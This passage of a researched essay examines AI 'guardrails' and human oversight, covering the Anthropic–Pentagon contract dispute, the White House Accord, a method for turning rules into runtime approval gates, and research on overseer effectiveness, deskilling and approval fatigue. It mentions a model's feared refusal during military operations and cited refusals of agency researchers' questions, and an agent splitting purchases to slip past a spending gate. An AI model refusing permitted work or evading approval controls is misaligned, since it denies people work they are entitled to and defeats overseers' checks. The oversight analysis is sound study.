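Anthropic's limits on military use were more precise than most of the Australian list, and a dispute over them went to court. The US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, began using the company's Claude models in 2024. By early 2026, the department wanted contracts that allowed "any lawful use". Anthropic insisted on excluding mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human involvement.

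Amodei (2026), the company's chief executive, gave a different reason for each limit in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. He argued that mass surveillance of Americans is incompatible with democratic values even where it is legal. The government can already buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble those records into a picture of anyone's life. He objected to autonomous weapons mainly because he considered current models too unreliable to use without putting soldiers and civilians at risk, though he accepted that such weapons may prove critical to national defence.

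Amodei called the two exceptions "safeguards". He used "guardrails" for the protections that autonomous weapons would need, which he said do not exist yet. Lawyers and journalists have since called the contract terms "guardrails".

The Pentagon threatened to remove Claude from its systems, to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and to use the Defense Production Act, which gives the government powers over private industry, to force the company to drop the limits. Amodei pointed out that the last two threats contradict each other, since one treats Claude as a danger and the other as essential. On 3 March 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws.

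The government's argument in court was about control over a tool that soldiers depend on. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the Pentagon feared people could die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation. As evidence, the Pentagon cited Claude's refusal to answer questions from researchers at one agency and Anthropic's claim that a possible military operation would violate its terms of use. That claim is hard to reconcile with Amodei's statement that the company had never objected to a particular military operation. The refusals are weaker evidence about the contract, because Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that Anthropic later resolved them.

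The courts have split. In August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on one of the two laws. Its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) calls the record behind the government's justification "slim" and finds that the designation was invalid and was unconstitutional retaliation against the company for speaking publicly about AI policy.

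On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the designation under the other law by two to one. The majority asked only whether Hegseth's judgment was reasonable, and decided that a supplier can be a risk without hostile intent. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the model after delivery, but the judges were satisfied that the company trained the model and could in theory send updates. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, would have required malicious intent.

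On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Krumins and Ligon, 2026, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). For now, the designation under the second law stands, and the Pentagon can keep Anthropic's products out of its contracts and subcontracts.

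Anthropic's limits are therefore contract terms that protect Americans from surveillance, and soldiers and civilians from unreliable weapons. Only the company maintains them, and a customer who dislikes them can go elsewhere. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon may choose its suppliers, so the dispute is over the penalty for refusing. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* describes a brief by 17 former officials, who argue that no company can keep its safety commitments if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes can lead to such a designation.

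Both sides could claim to be defending human control. Anthropic wanted a person to decide whom a weapon attacks, while the Pentagon wanted its commanders, not a supplier, to decide what the software does.

### A president as guardrail, then an accord

By 14 September 2026, President Donald Trump had rejected guardrails on AI, writing that the only one needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president, as Axios reported in *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only 'guardrail' AI needs*. Taken literally, this makes the president both the safeguard and the judge of whether it works, and gives AI developers no rules to follow.

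Two weeks later, on 29 September, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic had lost in the appeals court four days earlier. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the Accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding", but NDTV Profit reported that it is voluntary and not legally enforceable.

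The Accord is more specific than the President's earlier remark. An outside auditor can find problems that a company has missed or would prefer to hide. But the Accord is voluntary, and signatories can ignore the auditor without breaking any law, so it depends on the companies' cooperation. Trump promised to name someone to oversee it, and on 4 October he chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force", Gizmodo reported. The new office does not by itself make the Accord enforceable.

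### From a written rule to a working control

Even a binding rule backed by a regulator does not specify what an engineer should build. In *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*, the independent researcher Christopher Koch proposes a method for working out from a rule what to build. He applies it to several rules for an AI agent that buys supplies for a company, including one that requires human approval for purchases above 5,000 euros.

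The method starts with the purpose of the rule, which here is presumably to stop the agent from spending large sums on its own. The next step is to rewrite the rule as a list of seven parts, κ = ⟨*a*, *x*, *r*, *φ*, *δ*, *ε*, *o*⟩. For the approval rule, they could be:

- *a*, who acts: the purchasing agent
- *x*, the type of action: sending a purchase order
- *r*, what the rule protects: the company's money
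- *φ*, the condition: the order exceeds 5,000 euros
- *δ*, the decision: hold the order and ask a person
- *ε*, the evidence: a record of who asked, who approved and when
- *o*, the owner: the head of procurement

The third step is to ask whether software can enforce the rule while the agent is running. The approval rule is well suited to this because the amount is visible before the order goes out, and comparing it with a numerical threshold takes no ethical judgment. Checking afterwards could also be too late, because the money may be gone.

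Koch then assigns each rule to one or more layers. The governance layer contains the aim, the threshold, any exceptions and the name of the owner. The design layer determines what the agent can do. For instance, the company might give it no way to pay except through the ordering system. The runtime layer contains the gate that holds a large order until someone approves it. In the assurance layer, auditors use the log to check whether the gate ran. The last step is to name the evidence and the owner, since a rule without either is hard to audit.

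In the same example, the rule that the ranking of suppliers should be fair, explainable and open to challenge scores badly. No program can decide what is fair before each action, so Koch assigns this rule to the design of the ranking, periodic audits and human review of exceptions.

The approval rule also has gaps. An agent that needs 9,000 euros' worth of paper could place two orders of 4,500 euros each, and a gate that checks each order separately would let both through. Koch lists this sort of problem among those an evaluation should test for. A more serious gap is that the log records that someone clicked "approve", but not whether she read the order. The method also leaves anything ambiguous or high-impact to human judgment by default, so the hardest cases go to people whose attention the software cannot measure.

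Australia's fifth guardrail could be divided in a similar way. A button that reverses a decision belongs in the design, and a record of who reviewed what belongs at runtime. Checking whether reviewers understood what they were looking at belongs to assurance, and a company would have to test its staff to do it. It would be cheaper to skip the tests and claim that the button and the record provide meaningful oversight. Koch warns against translating a broad requirement into a narrow, misleading rule of thumb. His method is a design proposal with an invented example, and he leaves testing on real agents to future work.

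### Promising protection without a duty

The main objection to politicians' use of "guardrails" is that it lets a minister promise protection without saying who must do what, or who will enforce it. When the ten guardrails were proposed in 2024, the industry minister, Ed Husic, said that people want to know "there are protections in place" (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2024). None of the proposed duties was in force, and the government set them aside 15 months later. In November 2026 the home affairs minister, Tony Burke, called for "clear guardrails to protect Australians" (iTnews, *Gov proposes AI safety regulator*) on the day the government announced duties whose scope it had not defined.

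Dropping the word "guardrails" doesn't solve the problem. Australia's 2025 AI plan relied on existing law. The Greens senator David Shoebridge criticised the absence of guardrails, saying Australians deserve "real protections, not glib assurances", according to Australian Mining Review's *Federal Government's AI plan 'abandons' safety guardrails*.

A loose word like "guardrails" can be useful because people often have to agree on a direction before they can agree on details. A government that opened with penalties and thresholds might lose much of its support at the outset. The 2024 proposals paper took roughly this approach. It listed ten draft items, invited suggestions for additions or removals, and left the legal form open. But it did specify what developers and deployers should test, record and disclose, so the objection that the word is vague applies much more to the speeches and the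 lack of an enforcer than to the list.

It is less clear how much the loose word helps parties agree. Six competing companies signed the White House Accord, but they gave up little. Anthropic and the Pentagon could perhaps have signed a contract that promised "appropriate guardrails", then discovered during an operation that they meant different things. Precise terms exposed the disagreement earlier, with serious consequences for Anthropic. But precise terms do not always drive companies away. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Australian parliament they would welcome a law requiring them to report breaches by their agents, which is a specific duty with an obvious recipient.

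The defence holds for a consultation of limited length, but it is much weaker for Australia's guardrails, which have not led to a general duty of human oversight in more than two years.

### Harmful outputs and the ability to oversee

Most of these rules are meant to prevent harm from what AI systems produce or do. They include Australia's items on risk, data and testing, and the security controls proposed for frontier companies. Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance is similar, although it restricts how a customer uses outputs that may be accurate.

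Other rules give information to people who might intervene. Records, incident reports, independent evaluations and the Accord's outside auditor help an institution see that something has gone wrong. These rules depend on the institution having staff who can understand the information. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reported that the Australian Computer Society raised this issue about the November proposals, asking where the qualified evaluators were in the plan.

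The ban on autonomous weapons requires a person to take part in the decision to attack, but it does not ensure that the person is well informed, has time to think or would ever overrule the machine. Only Australia's fifth guardrail set requirements for the overseers themselves, requiring that they can interpret the system's outputs and know its limits. It would have covered their knowledge and access, but not their time, attention or willingness to object. Australia's guidance on human oversight of AI remains voluntary.

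## What oversight ability consists of

*Oversight ability* is the knowledge, attention, time, authority and motivation that a person or institution needs to notice that an AI system is wrong and act on it. If a hospital appoints a pharmacist to oversee its chatbot, whether she would catch and withdraw a wrong answer about ibuprofen depends on whether she knows the chatbot's typical mistakes, has the time and motivation to check its replies, and has the authority to withdraw them. It is much harder to check whether she has this ability than to record her appointment in a compliance file.

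### Conditions for an effective overseer

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, take reducing risk to be the main purpose of oversight and ask what a person needs in order to do that reliably. They give four conditions:

- *Causal power*: the overseer has "the power to establish a sufficient causal connection" to the relevant part of the world.
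- *Epistemic access*: the overseer has "sufficient knowledge of their decision situation".
- *Self-control*: the overseer can choose any course of action open to them and follow through with it.
- *Fitting intentions*: the overseer has intentions "that are fitting for their role".

A person is an effective overseer if and only if they have causal power, epistemic access and self-control, and want to do the job properly. On this account, the first three conditions are also what make someone morally responsible for an outcome. A hospital therefore can't fairly blame a pharmacist for missing an error that it gave her no way to see.

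Causal power excludes what Sterz and colleagues call "pseudo-options", such as pressing a stop button that doesn't work or taking actions that the workplace ignores by default. A costly option still counts, so someone who could halt a whole production line has causal power even if doing so would usually be foolish. Epistemic access requires the overseer to know enough, though not perfectly, about what the system is doing, what could go wrong, how to intervene and what the intervention would cause.

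Self-control depends on the job as well as the person. An overseer lacks self-control if watching a fleet of self-driving cars is so dull that any normal person's mind would wander. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on design workshops, connects this condition to stimulating work and autonomy. Fitting intentions matter because an overseer can also use the other conditions for a bad purpose. A racist who supervises a university admissions system could use his knowledge and authority to mark down applicants of colour whom the system had ranked highly.

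The words "sufficient" and "fitting" are vague. Sterz and colleagues say this is deliberate, because overseeing a factory robot takes different kinds of power and knowledge from overseeing an admissions tool. But they don't discuss how much is enough in a given setting, which is what a hospital or a court would most want to know.

### From one overseer to several layers

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) builds on these conditions, and two of its contributors also worked on the earlier paper. The biggest change is that it judges oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. A pharmacist could meet all four conditions for every transcript she reads and still miss most of the chatbot's errors because they are in transcripts she never opens.

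They also divide the work into at least three layers. In *real-time oversight*, a radiologist might correct an AI-written report about one patient. In *systemic oversight*, a developer might notice that the model's accuracy has drifted across many patients and retrain it. In *compliance oversight*, an officer enforces laws and contracts, for example by ordering retraining after reports from patients. The hospital would need somebody in the systemic layer to notice that the chatbot sends men to the doctor more often than women.

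The framework breaks epistemic access into three questions, which are whether the information is available, whether the overseer can detect it, and whether she interprets it correctly. Suppose the chatbot gives unsafe advice to the patient on blood thinners. The pharmacist's screen may not list the patient's medicines. It may list them three pages down, where she misses them. Or she may see them and not know about the interaction. New software would add the missing list and a better layout would make it easier to find, but only training would teach her about the interaction.

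Gaube and colleagues distinguish the overseer's capability to intervene, which includes authority, skill and willingness, from whether the intervention is feasible at the time. The pharmacist may have the authority to switch off the chatbot, but doing so may not be feasible on a night when nobody else can answer patients.

Human oversight can have three increasingly demanding goals. *Handover* means that a person takes over when the system fails or reaches its limits. *Error detection* means that she finds bad outputs and decides whether to override them. *Synergy* means that she also leaves good outputs alone, and does both well enough that she and the system together do better than either would alone. An overseer who corrects ten errors and introduces twelve of her own has detected errors but made the results worse.

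The researchers turned the framework into a template and filled it in for hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, they found that responsibility could fall between two official overseers. That is useful to discover on paper, but they didn't measure whether the template reduces harm.

### Control and oversight

Writers on AI often use "control" and "oversight" as if they meant the same thing. The meaning of "human control" also varies. *Human Control Is the Anchor, Not the Answer* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) found that it meant limits on what agents may do in one Reddit community, and trust and legitimacy in another. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) proposes a firmer distinction, in which control happens before or during a system's operation, is part of its day-to-day running, and aims to prevent failures. Oversight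 happens afterwards or at the level of policy and governance, and aims to detect failures, repair them or give people incentives to avoid future ones.

A dose limit programmed into a hospital's infusion pump is control, while a monthly review of the pump's errors is oversight. Oversight can prevent harm only by triggering some form of control. An alarm about an unusual dose, for example, can't protect the patient unless someone can stop the pump.

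The distinction between oversight and control is not always clear. Manheim and Homewood classify live monitoring by people as "active oversight", even though it happens during operation. They also accept that a factory inspector who rejects faulty products could be part of a controlled production system or a separate overseer of it, depending on where managers draw the system's boundary. "Human oversight" in European law covers both activities, since it includes monitoring a system and stopping it. The distinction still helps find gaps, because a company may have many ways to discover a failure but none to prevent it.

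Some systems, such as a car's fuel injection, run too fast for people to intervene live, so engineers have to set their limits in advance. Others are too poorly understood for watching them to help much. When a language model changes code in a complex program, for example, even the program's developers often can't tell what the change will affect.

According to Manheim and Homewood, all oversight depends on the ability to detect failures. They distinguish reviewers who overlook a failure they could have recognised from reviewers who don't understand the system well enough to recognise it. A second reviewer may catch what the first overlooked, but ten pharmacists who have never heard of a drug interaction will all miss it.

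They suggest a simple measure for organisations with nothing better: coverage × detection × remediation. Suppose pharmacists read 10 percent of the chatbot's transcripts, notice half of the errors in them, and correct 80 percent of those in time. If errors are spread evenly, the hospital corrects

0.10 × 0.50 × 0.80 = 0.04

or 4 percent of them. Its compliance file could still truthfully record that a qualified person oversees the chatbot. Sending the riskiest transcripts to the pharmacists first would raise the figure, while hiring better pharmacists could at most double it.

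### What European law asks of an overseer

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, with the aim of preventing or minimising risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. In the text that the European Parliament approved in 2024, which Sterz and colleagues analyse, the overseer must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

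- (a) understand the system's capacities and limits and monitor its operation, including for anomalies;
- (b) remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated suggestion even when available evidence shows it is wrong;
- (c) interpret the output correctly;
- (d) decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- (e) intervene, or stop the system safely with a button or similar procedure.

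Items (a) and (c) correspond to epistemic access, and (d) and (e) to causal power and self-control. Awareness of automation bias involves both knowledge and self-control, although overseers can be aware of the bias and still fail to resist it. Article 26 also requires deployers to ensure that overseers have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The law has little that directly corresponds to fitting intentions, since it regulates conduct, though the threat of penalties may encourage people to do the job.

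Sterz and colleagues also notice that the list mentions the system's output but not its input. A reply saying that ibuprofen is suitable for back pain may look fine until the pharmacist sees that the patient mentioned blood thinners. None of the five items mentions time either.

These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The technical standards that would translate Article 14 into engineering requirements have also been delayed repeatedly, according to Rost's *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026).

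An older rule, Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), depends on whether a person took part in a decision at all. It gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects. A company could try to avoid the rule by having an employee click "confirm".

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) quotes guidance from the Article 29 Working Party, a European data protection body, that oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". The UK's Information Commissioner's Office says that a decision doesn't fall outside Article 22 just because a human has "rubberstamped" it. Both bodies expect the reviewer to have the competence and authority to overrule the system, and to weigh its recommendation alongside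 all other relevant information.

A bank employee who confirms a list of loan refusals without opening the files would fail this test. Other cases are harder to judge, and Green points out that none of the policies he examined sets a standard for deciding them. A reviewer's record of agreement doesn't show whether they pass, because someone who agrees with the system 99 times out of 100 may be careless or may be supervising a very good system.

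### Four overseers who can't do the job

Suppose a doctor may overrule an AI system's assessment of any scan, but her schedule gives her 200 scans an hour, or 18 seconds each. She knows medicine but lacks epistemic access, because she can't learn enough about one scan before the next arrives. Sterz and colleagues note that in extreme cases time pressure also removes causal power, because the chance to override an output passes before anyone can act. Time is not one of their conditions, but it is worth listing separately in a definition of oversight ability, because a hospital could otherwise send this doctor for training she doesn't need.

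An engineer at a lender has the opposite problem. She has found the data error that makes a model refuse good applicants, but she can't switch the model off, and her manager files her reports unread. She lacks causal power, and her reports are a pseudo-option. Reporting the error could be enough if it led someone to fix it. Sterz and colleagues accept that an overseer of an admissions tool might only need to disregard an output and report the problem to the provider.

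A clerk who reviews automated decisions on welfare benefits has the files, the training and an override button, but he earns a bonus for every case he closes. He lacks fitting intentions, even if he is only inclined to agree quickly and not dishonest. Gaube and colleagues note that productivity targets that reward rapid acceptance undermine oversight. From the outside, the clerk looks much like the doctor, because both approve cases after a glance. But more time per case would help the doctor, whereas the clerk might use it to close more cases. Requiring a written report after every override could make his oversight worse, since agreeing would then also save him work.

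Finally, a regulator may have the legal power to withdraw a product but no staff who can test it, so it relies on the developer to explain the risks. It lacks epistemic access of its own and has no independent way to notice if the developer leaves something out. Its intentions may also suffer if its officials avoid offending the developer because no one else can answer their questions.

The UK's AI Security Institute tests advanced models for the government. It employs its own evaluators and publishes its testing software, but Rost finds that it can't compel a company to give it access, require changes to a model or block a release. It therefore lacks causal power, and its knowledge depends on the companies' cooperation. Rost rates the arrangement "failing" on the capacity to correct or halt AI systems. The rating is one analyst's judgment, but the institute's lack of these legal powers is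 a fact. Even with full access, tests can show that a model has a dangerous capability but can't prove that it lacks one.

### Green's argument against relying on human oversight

Green argues that many official policies assume an ability that most overseers don't have. His argument has four steps:

1. Policies allow governments to use algorithms in important decisions on condition that a person oversees them.
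2. This condition protects the public only if people can do what the policies expect of them.
3. The evidence shows that people mostly can't.
4. The condition therefore makes flawed algorithms look acceptable without fixing them, and shifts blame from vendors and agencies to the staff who operate them.

A survey of 41 policy documents found that 20 restricted decisions made solely by machines, 14 stressed human discretion, and seven required "meaningful" human involvement. Twelve of the laws on solely automated decisions gave people a right to ask for human intervention, but only after the decision, when the harm may already have happened.

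The right to override an algorithm does not ensure good oversight. Police in London had that right but trusted a live facial recognition system too much, judging its matches to be correct at three times the actual rate. Judges in several US jurisdictions also had it, and they have often overridden an algorithm's recommendation to release a defendant. Studies found that these judges often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score, so their departures from the algorithm added bias.

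In one exception, staff who used a risk-scoring tool for child welfare cases in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of its errors. Green reports this result but gives it less weight than the larger number of studies that suggest the opposite. Those studies mostly concern risk scores, forecasts and face matching, so they are indirect evidence of how well people check a chatbot's prose.

The argument that poor human oversight ends up legitimising algorithms is partly a claim about politics, and court decisions give it some support. The supreme courts of Indiana and Wisconsin both accepted risk scores in criminal sentencing because judges keep their discretion. The Wisconsin court acknowledged that the tool, COMPAS, was imperfect. But as Rost notes, it also required written warnings about the tool's limits and barred judges from treating the score as decisive. Judges' discretion therefore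 helped make the tool acceptable, but the court did not treat it as a sufficient safeguard on its own.

Green proposes what he calls institutional oversight. Before using an algorithm, a government agency would have to justify it in writing and show evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could not use the algorithm without approval. Green does not want governments to ban algorithms altogether or to let them decide without human oversight.

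### Replies to Green

Sterz and colleagues answer that the evidence is mixed and that poor results don't show that oversight is bound to fail. People have caught automated errors in some studies, and researchers now know more about what helps. On this view, the judges and police officers may have failed because they lacked one of the four conditions, which could be supplied.

The reply is reasonable, but if every failure counts as proof that a condition was missing, no experiment could show that human oversight doesn't work. To avoid this, researchers would have to check which overseers meet the conditions before the test, then see whether those overseers catch more errors than the others.

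Sterz and colleagues cite as one positive example a method in which the machine offers a short list of answers, with a guaranteed probability that the right one is on it. If the list has a single entry, the decision goes through automatically, and otherwise a person chooses. In some tasks, people were more accurate when they could choose only from the list. That is good evidence that people and machines can work well together, but weaker evidence for oversight, because if the right answer is missing from 5 percent of the lists, the person can't correct any of those cases.

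Xie and Cullen (2025), in *Beyond Procedural Compliance*, respond that people could learn to oversee AI. They argue that current rules depend on this ability without providing a way to develop it, and they want schools, professional training and adult education to teach it. Their paper is purely theoretical, so it can't show that such teaching would change Green's results. Their criticism of the rules is also too broad, since Article 26 of the AI Act requires deployers to ensure that overseers have training. The criticism applies better to members of the public, who have no training when they encounter AI systems.

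*Don't blame me* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants oversaw a system in a scenario that ended with a drone crash. Those who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less causally connected to the crash, than those who had one. This suggests that overseers notice when their role is a formality, which makes it harder to defend holding them responsible. But the finding concerns how people felt, and doesn't show whether a real choice would have led them to correct more of the system's errors.

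Much of the disagreement comes from how narrowly Green defines "human oversight". He uses the term for a person's judgment at the moment an algorithm makes a particular decision. This is the real-time layer in the framework by Gaube and colleagues, who also cite him when they warn of an illusion of control. His argument doesn't apply to the analyst who looks for patterns over thousands of cases or the officer who can order a system withdrawn, and his own proposal would strengthen that kind of scrutiny.

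Researchers still disagree about who has to prove what about oversight. Green would keep an algorithm out of use until the agency shows that its overseers are effective. Manheim and Homewood similarly argue that the developer or deployer of any AI system must make the case that its supervision is sufficient for the risk, and that pointing to a human in the loop does not make that case. Sterz and colleagues are more worried that governments will discard a useful safeguard before anyone has properly defined it.

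Green's position on the burden of proof seems stronger for decisions about prison or welfare benefits, where the person harmed by a missed error had no say in adopting the system. A hospital that accepted this burden would have to measure what share of the chatbot's mistakes its pharmacists catch. It would also have to repeat the measurement, because a year of supervising the chatbot may change how well they catch mistakes.

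## How supervising AI can weaken the supervisor

A pharmacist who spends a year supervising a chatbot reads its answers about drug interactions instead of working them out herself, as she used to. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that this kind of change wears away the abilities that oversight needs, so that "oversight degrades the overseer". If they are right, a hospital could start with qualified reviewers who have enough time and authority and still end up with poor oversight. It might not notice, because nothing would visibly fail.

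### Bainbridge's irony

Lisanne Bainbridge described the problem in a 1983 paper, *Ironies of Automation*. The more an automated system can do, the more its operator's skills and awareness of the situation decline, so the operator is least prepared at the moment when somebody has to step in. Mitchell and colleagues credit her with the idea and apply it to AI agents. In outline, their argument runs:

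1. Overseeing an AI system reliably takes skill in the task and attention to what the system is doing.
2. People keep up this skill and attention through practice at the task.
3. The AI system takes over much of the task, so its overseers get less practice.
4. Their ability to oversee it therefore declines as they rely on it more.

Overseeing an AI system takes skill and attention, especially when the system is an agent. The overseer has to follow its plan, its choice of tools and its intermediate results, which often appear faster than anyone can read them. The AI also usually does the tasks that would have given the overseer practice, since people mostly buy these systems to save work.

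The claim about practice is less certain. Checking 40 answers a day might keep a pharmacist's knowledge fresh, much as correcting other people's grammar keeps an editor from forgetting it. The argument holds only if checking is a poor substitute for doing the work, which has to be settled by evidence.

The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* starts from similar premises but draws a stronger conclusion, that better AI can make oversight worse. In its example, a lawyer who spends two years reviewing contracts drafted by AI may become less able to spot a strategic omission. The article also claims that in many cases today the overseer could no longer do the job unaided, but it offers no data on how many.

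"Decline" can mean several things here. Suppose three pharmacists each approve the chatbot's wrong answer about ibuprofen. Anna has forgotten that ibuprofen interacts with blood thinners, because the chatbot has handled such questions for years. Ben qualified after the chatbot arrived and never learned about the interaction properly. Carla knows about it, but this is her 90th transcript today and she has stopped reading closely.

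Anna and Ben are both examples of *deskilling*, which means losing a skill, or failing to acquire one, because a machine does the work. Carla has lost attention. A break would help her, though not Anna or Ben, and she might catch the same mistake tomorrow morning. Her lapse could be automation bias, if she accepts the answer because the chatbot gave it, or *approval fatigue*, in which people check less carefully after having to approve many things in a row.

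### When a better system lets more errors through

If a person reviews every output, the share of outputs that are wrong and still get through is

AI's error rate × share of errors the reviewer misses

Suppose the hospital replaces its chatbot with one that makes half as many mistakes, and the pharmacists, who now rarely see a mistake, catch a smaller share of them. With invented figures, the result for 10,000 answers could be:

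| | Errors made | Errors caught | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old chatbot | 200 (2%) | 160 (80% of errors) | 40 (0.4% of answers) |
| New chatbot | 100 (1%) | 40 (40% of errors) | 60 (0.6% of answers) |

Patients receive more wrong answers from the better chatbot. To do at least as well as before, the pharmacists must catch at least 60 of the 100 errors, so that no more than 40 reach patients.

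This reversal can only happen where oversight was good to begin with. Halving the number of errors leaves more of them uncorrected only if the share that reviewers miss more than doubles. That can happen if pharmacists missed 20 percent of errors before, but not if they missed more than half, because the share can't exceed 100 percent. It also can't happen if they read only a tenth of the transcripts, because they miss every error in the rest. In that case, with the catch rates in the table, 1.84 percent of the old chatbot's answers would be wrong and uncorrected, compared with 0.96 percent of the new one's.

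The catch rate can also fall without any change in the pharmacists, because a better chatbot may have stopped making the obvious mistakes, leaving ones that are harder for anybody to spot. To find out whether the pharmacists have got worse, the hospital would have to test them on errors of the same difficulty before and after.

### Lapses of attention

Some of the classic evidence on automation bias comes from pilots. According to a World Economic Forum article, professional pilots in flight simulators failed to act on problems that an automated system had missed, or followed its faulty prompts without cross-checking. They made errors about 55 percent of the time in scenarios where the information they needed was available. The pilots had the skill to do better, so the cause was probably inattention. But the article does not name the studies, give the number of pilots, or report how often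 pilots without the automated prompts made the same errors. Without that comparison, it is unclear how many of the errors the automation caused.

Recent data on approvals come from Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software. For much of its history, it has asked users for permission before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's engineers wrote in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* that repeatedly approving these requests leads to approval fatigue. In August 2026, the company published figures in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, which announced that an automated check would replace most of the permission requests.

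Users approve 97 percent of the permission prompts, which Anthropic takes as a sign that many users click through by reflex. But most of the commands are probably harmless, and if 97 percent are, a perfectly attentive user would also approve 97 percent. Users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude submits for approval, so they don't accept everything they see. This contrast doesn't settle whether they approve commands by reflex, because a plan for a whole task gives people more to disagree with than a single command does.

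Users' settings are more direct evidence of approval without review. By June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt, a share growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode with no permission prompts at all. Some of these users may have chosen sensibly, for instance because they run the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can do little damage.

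Anthropic also tested attention in an experiment with 1,053 professional testers, hired through a research vendor for a coding study in a specially built environment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Only 143, or 13.6 percent, refused the command. About 17 percent refused when it appeared early in a session, and about 5 percent when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

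Approval fatigue would explain the fall from 17 to 5 percent. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Anthropic does not say whether it placed the command at random, and the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been fast clickers from the start. The testers also had no code of their own to lose, which may have made them less careful than they would be at work. Anthropic had an interest in the result too, since it published the study to justify its own replacement for human review.

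Even taken at face value, fatigue accounts for only a small part of the failure. Testers missed about 83 percent of the dangerous commands early on and 95 percent later, so an agent that issued about 13 percent fewer dangerous commands would offset the whole decline. The bigger problem is that even fresh testers barely reviewed the commands. A long stream of mostly routine prompts seems a poor use of a reviewer, whether or not it also tires them.

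Mitchell and colleagues suggest that people supervise agents less carefully even when they aren't tired, because they are also trying to get their own work done and every careful check delays it. In one study they cite, experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Such shortcuts usually turn out fine, so people have little reason to give them up.

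### Skills that experts already have

To test for a loss of skill, researchers have to take the AI away and measure what people can still do. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) did this with 19 doctors who examine the bowel with a camera. Each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. At the end of 2021, four Polish centres introduced software that marks possible polyps on the doctor's screen, and used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared 795 examinations from the three months before the software was introduced with 648 from the three months after, all done without AI.

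Before the software arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of examinations. Afterwards, the rate was 22.4 percent in examinations they did without AI. The difference was 6.0 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusting for the patients' age and sex hardly changed the result.

This is a relative fall of about 21 percent. If the catch rate of the pharmacists in the worked example fell by the same proportion, from 80 percent to about 63 percent, the better chatbot would still have slightly fewer wrong and uncorrected answers, at 0.37 percent instead of 0.4 percent. This is a rough illustration, and it assumes that the patients in both periods were equally likely to have adenomas.

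The two periods may have differed in more than the use of AI. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more people from their waiting lists. They performed 1,382 examinations in the second period, with and without AI, compared with 795 in the first. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, and the researchers had no record of how long each inspection took.

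Even with the AI on, doctors in the second period found adenomas in 25.3 percent of examinations, compared with 28.4 percent before they had ever used it, although the difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may have overstated the benefits of AI by comparing it with doctors whose skills it had already weakened. But the lower figure could also be due to something unrelated to AI that reduced detection for everyone that winter.

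Even if the software caused the decline, the doctors probably did not lose a skill. They had 27.6 years of experience on average, and three months is a short time to forget a skill. Budzyń and colleagues propose that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated, focused and responsible when they work without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors reading mammograms detected less when they expected AI support. If this explanation is right, the Polish doctors resemble Carla more than Anna, despite the word "deskilling" in the paper's title.

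A Norwegian trial found no loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases, before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers removed it. Mori had also worked on the Polish study. The trial measured how often a doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more:

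| | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
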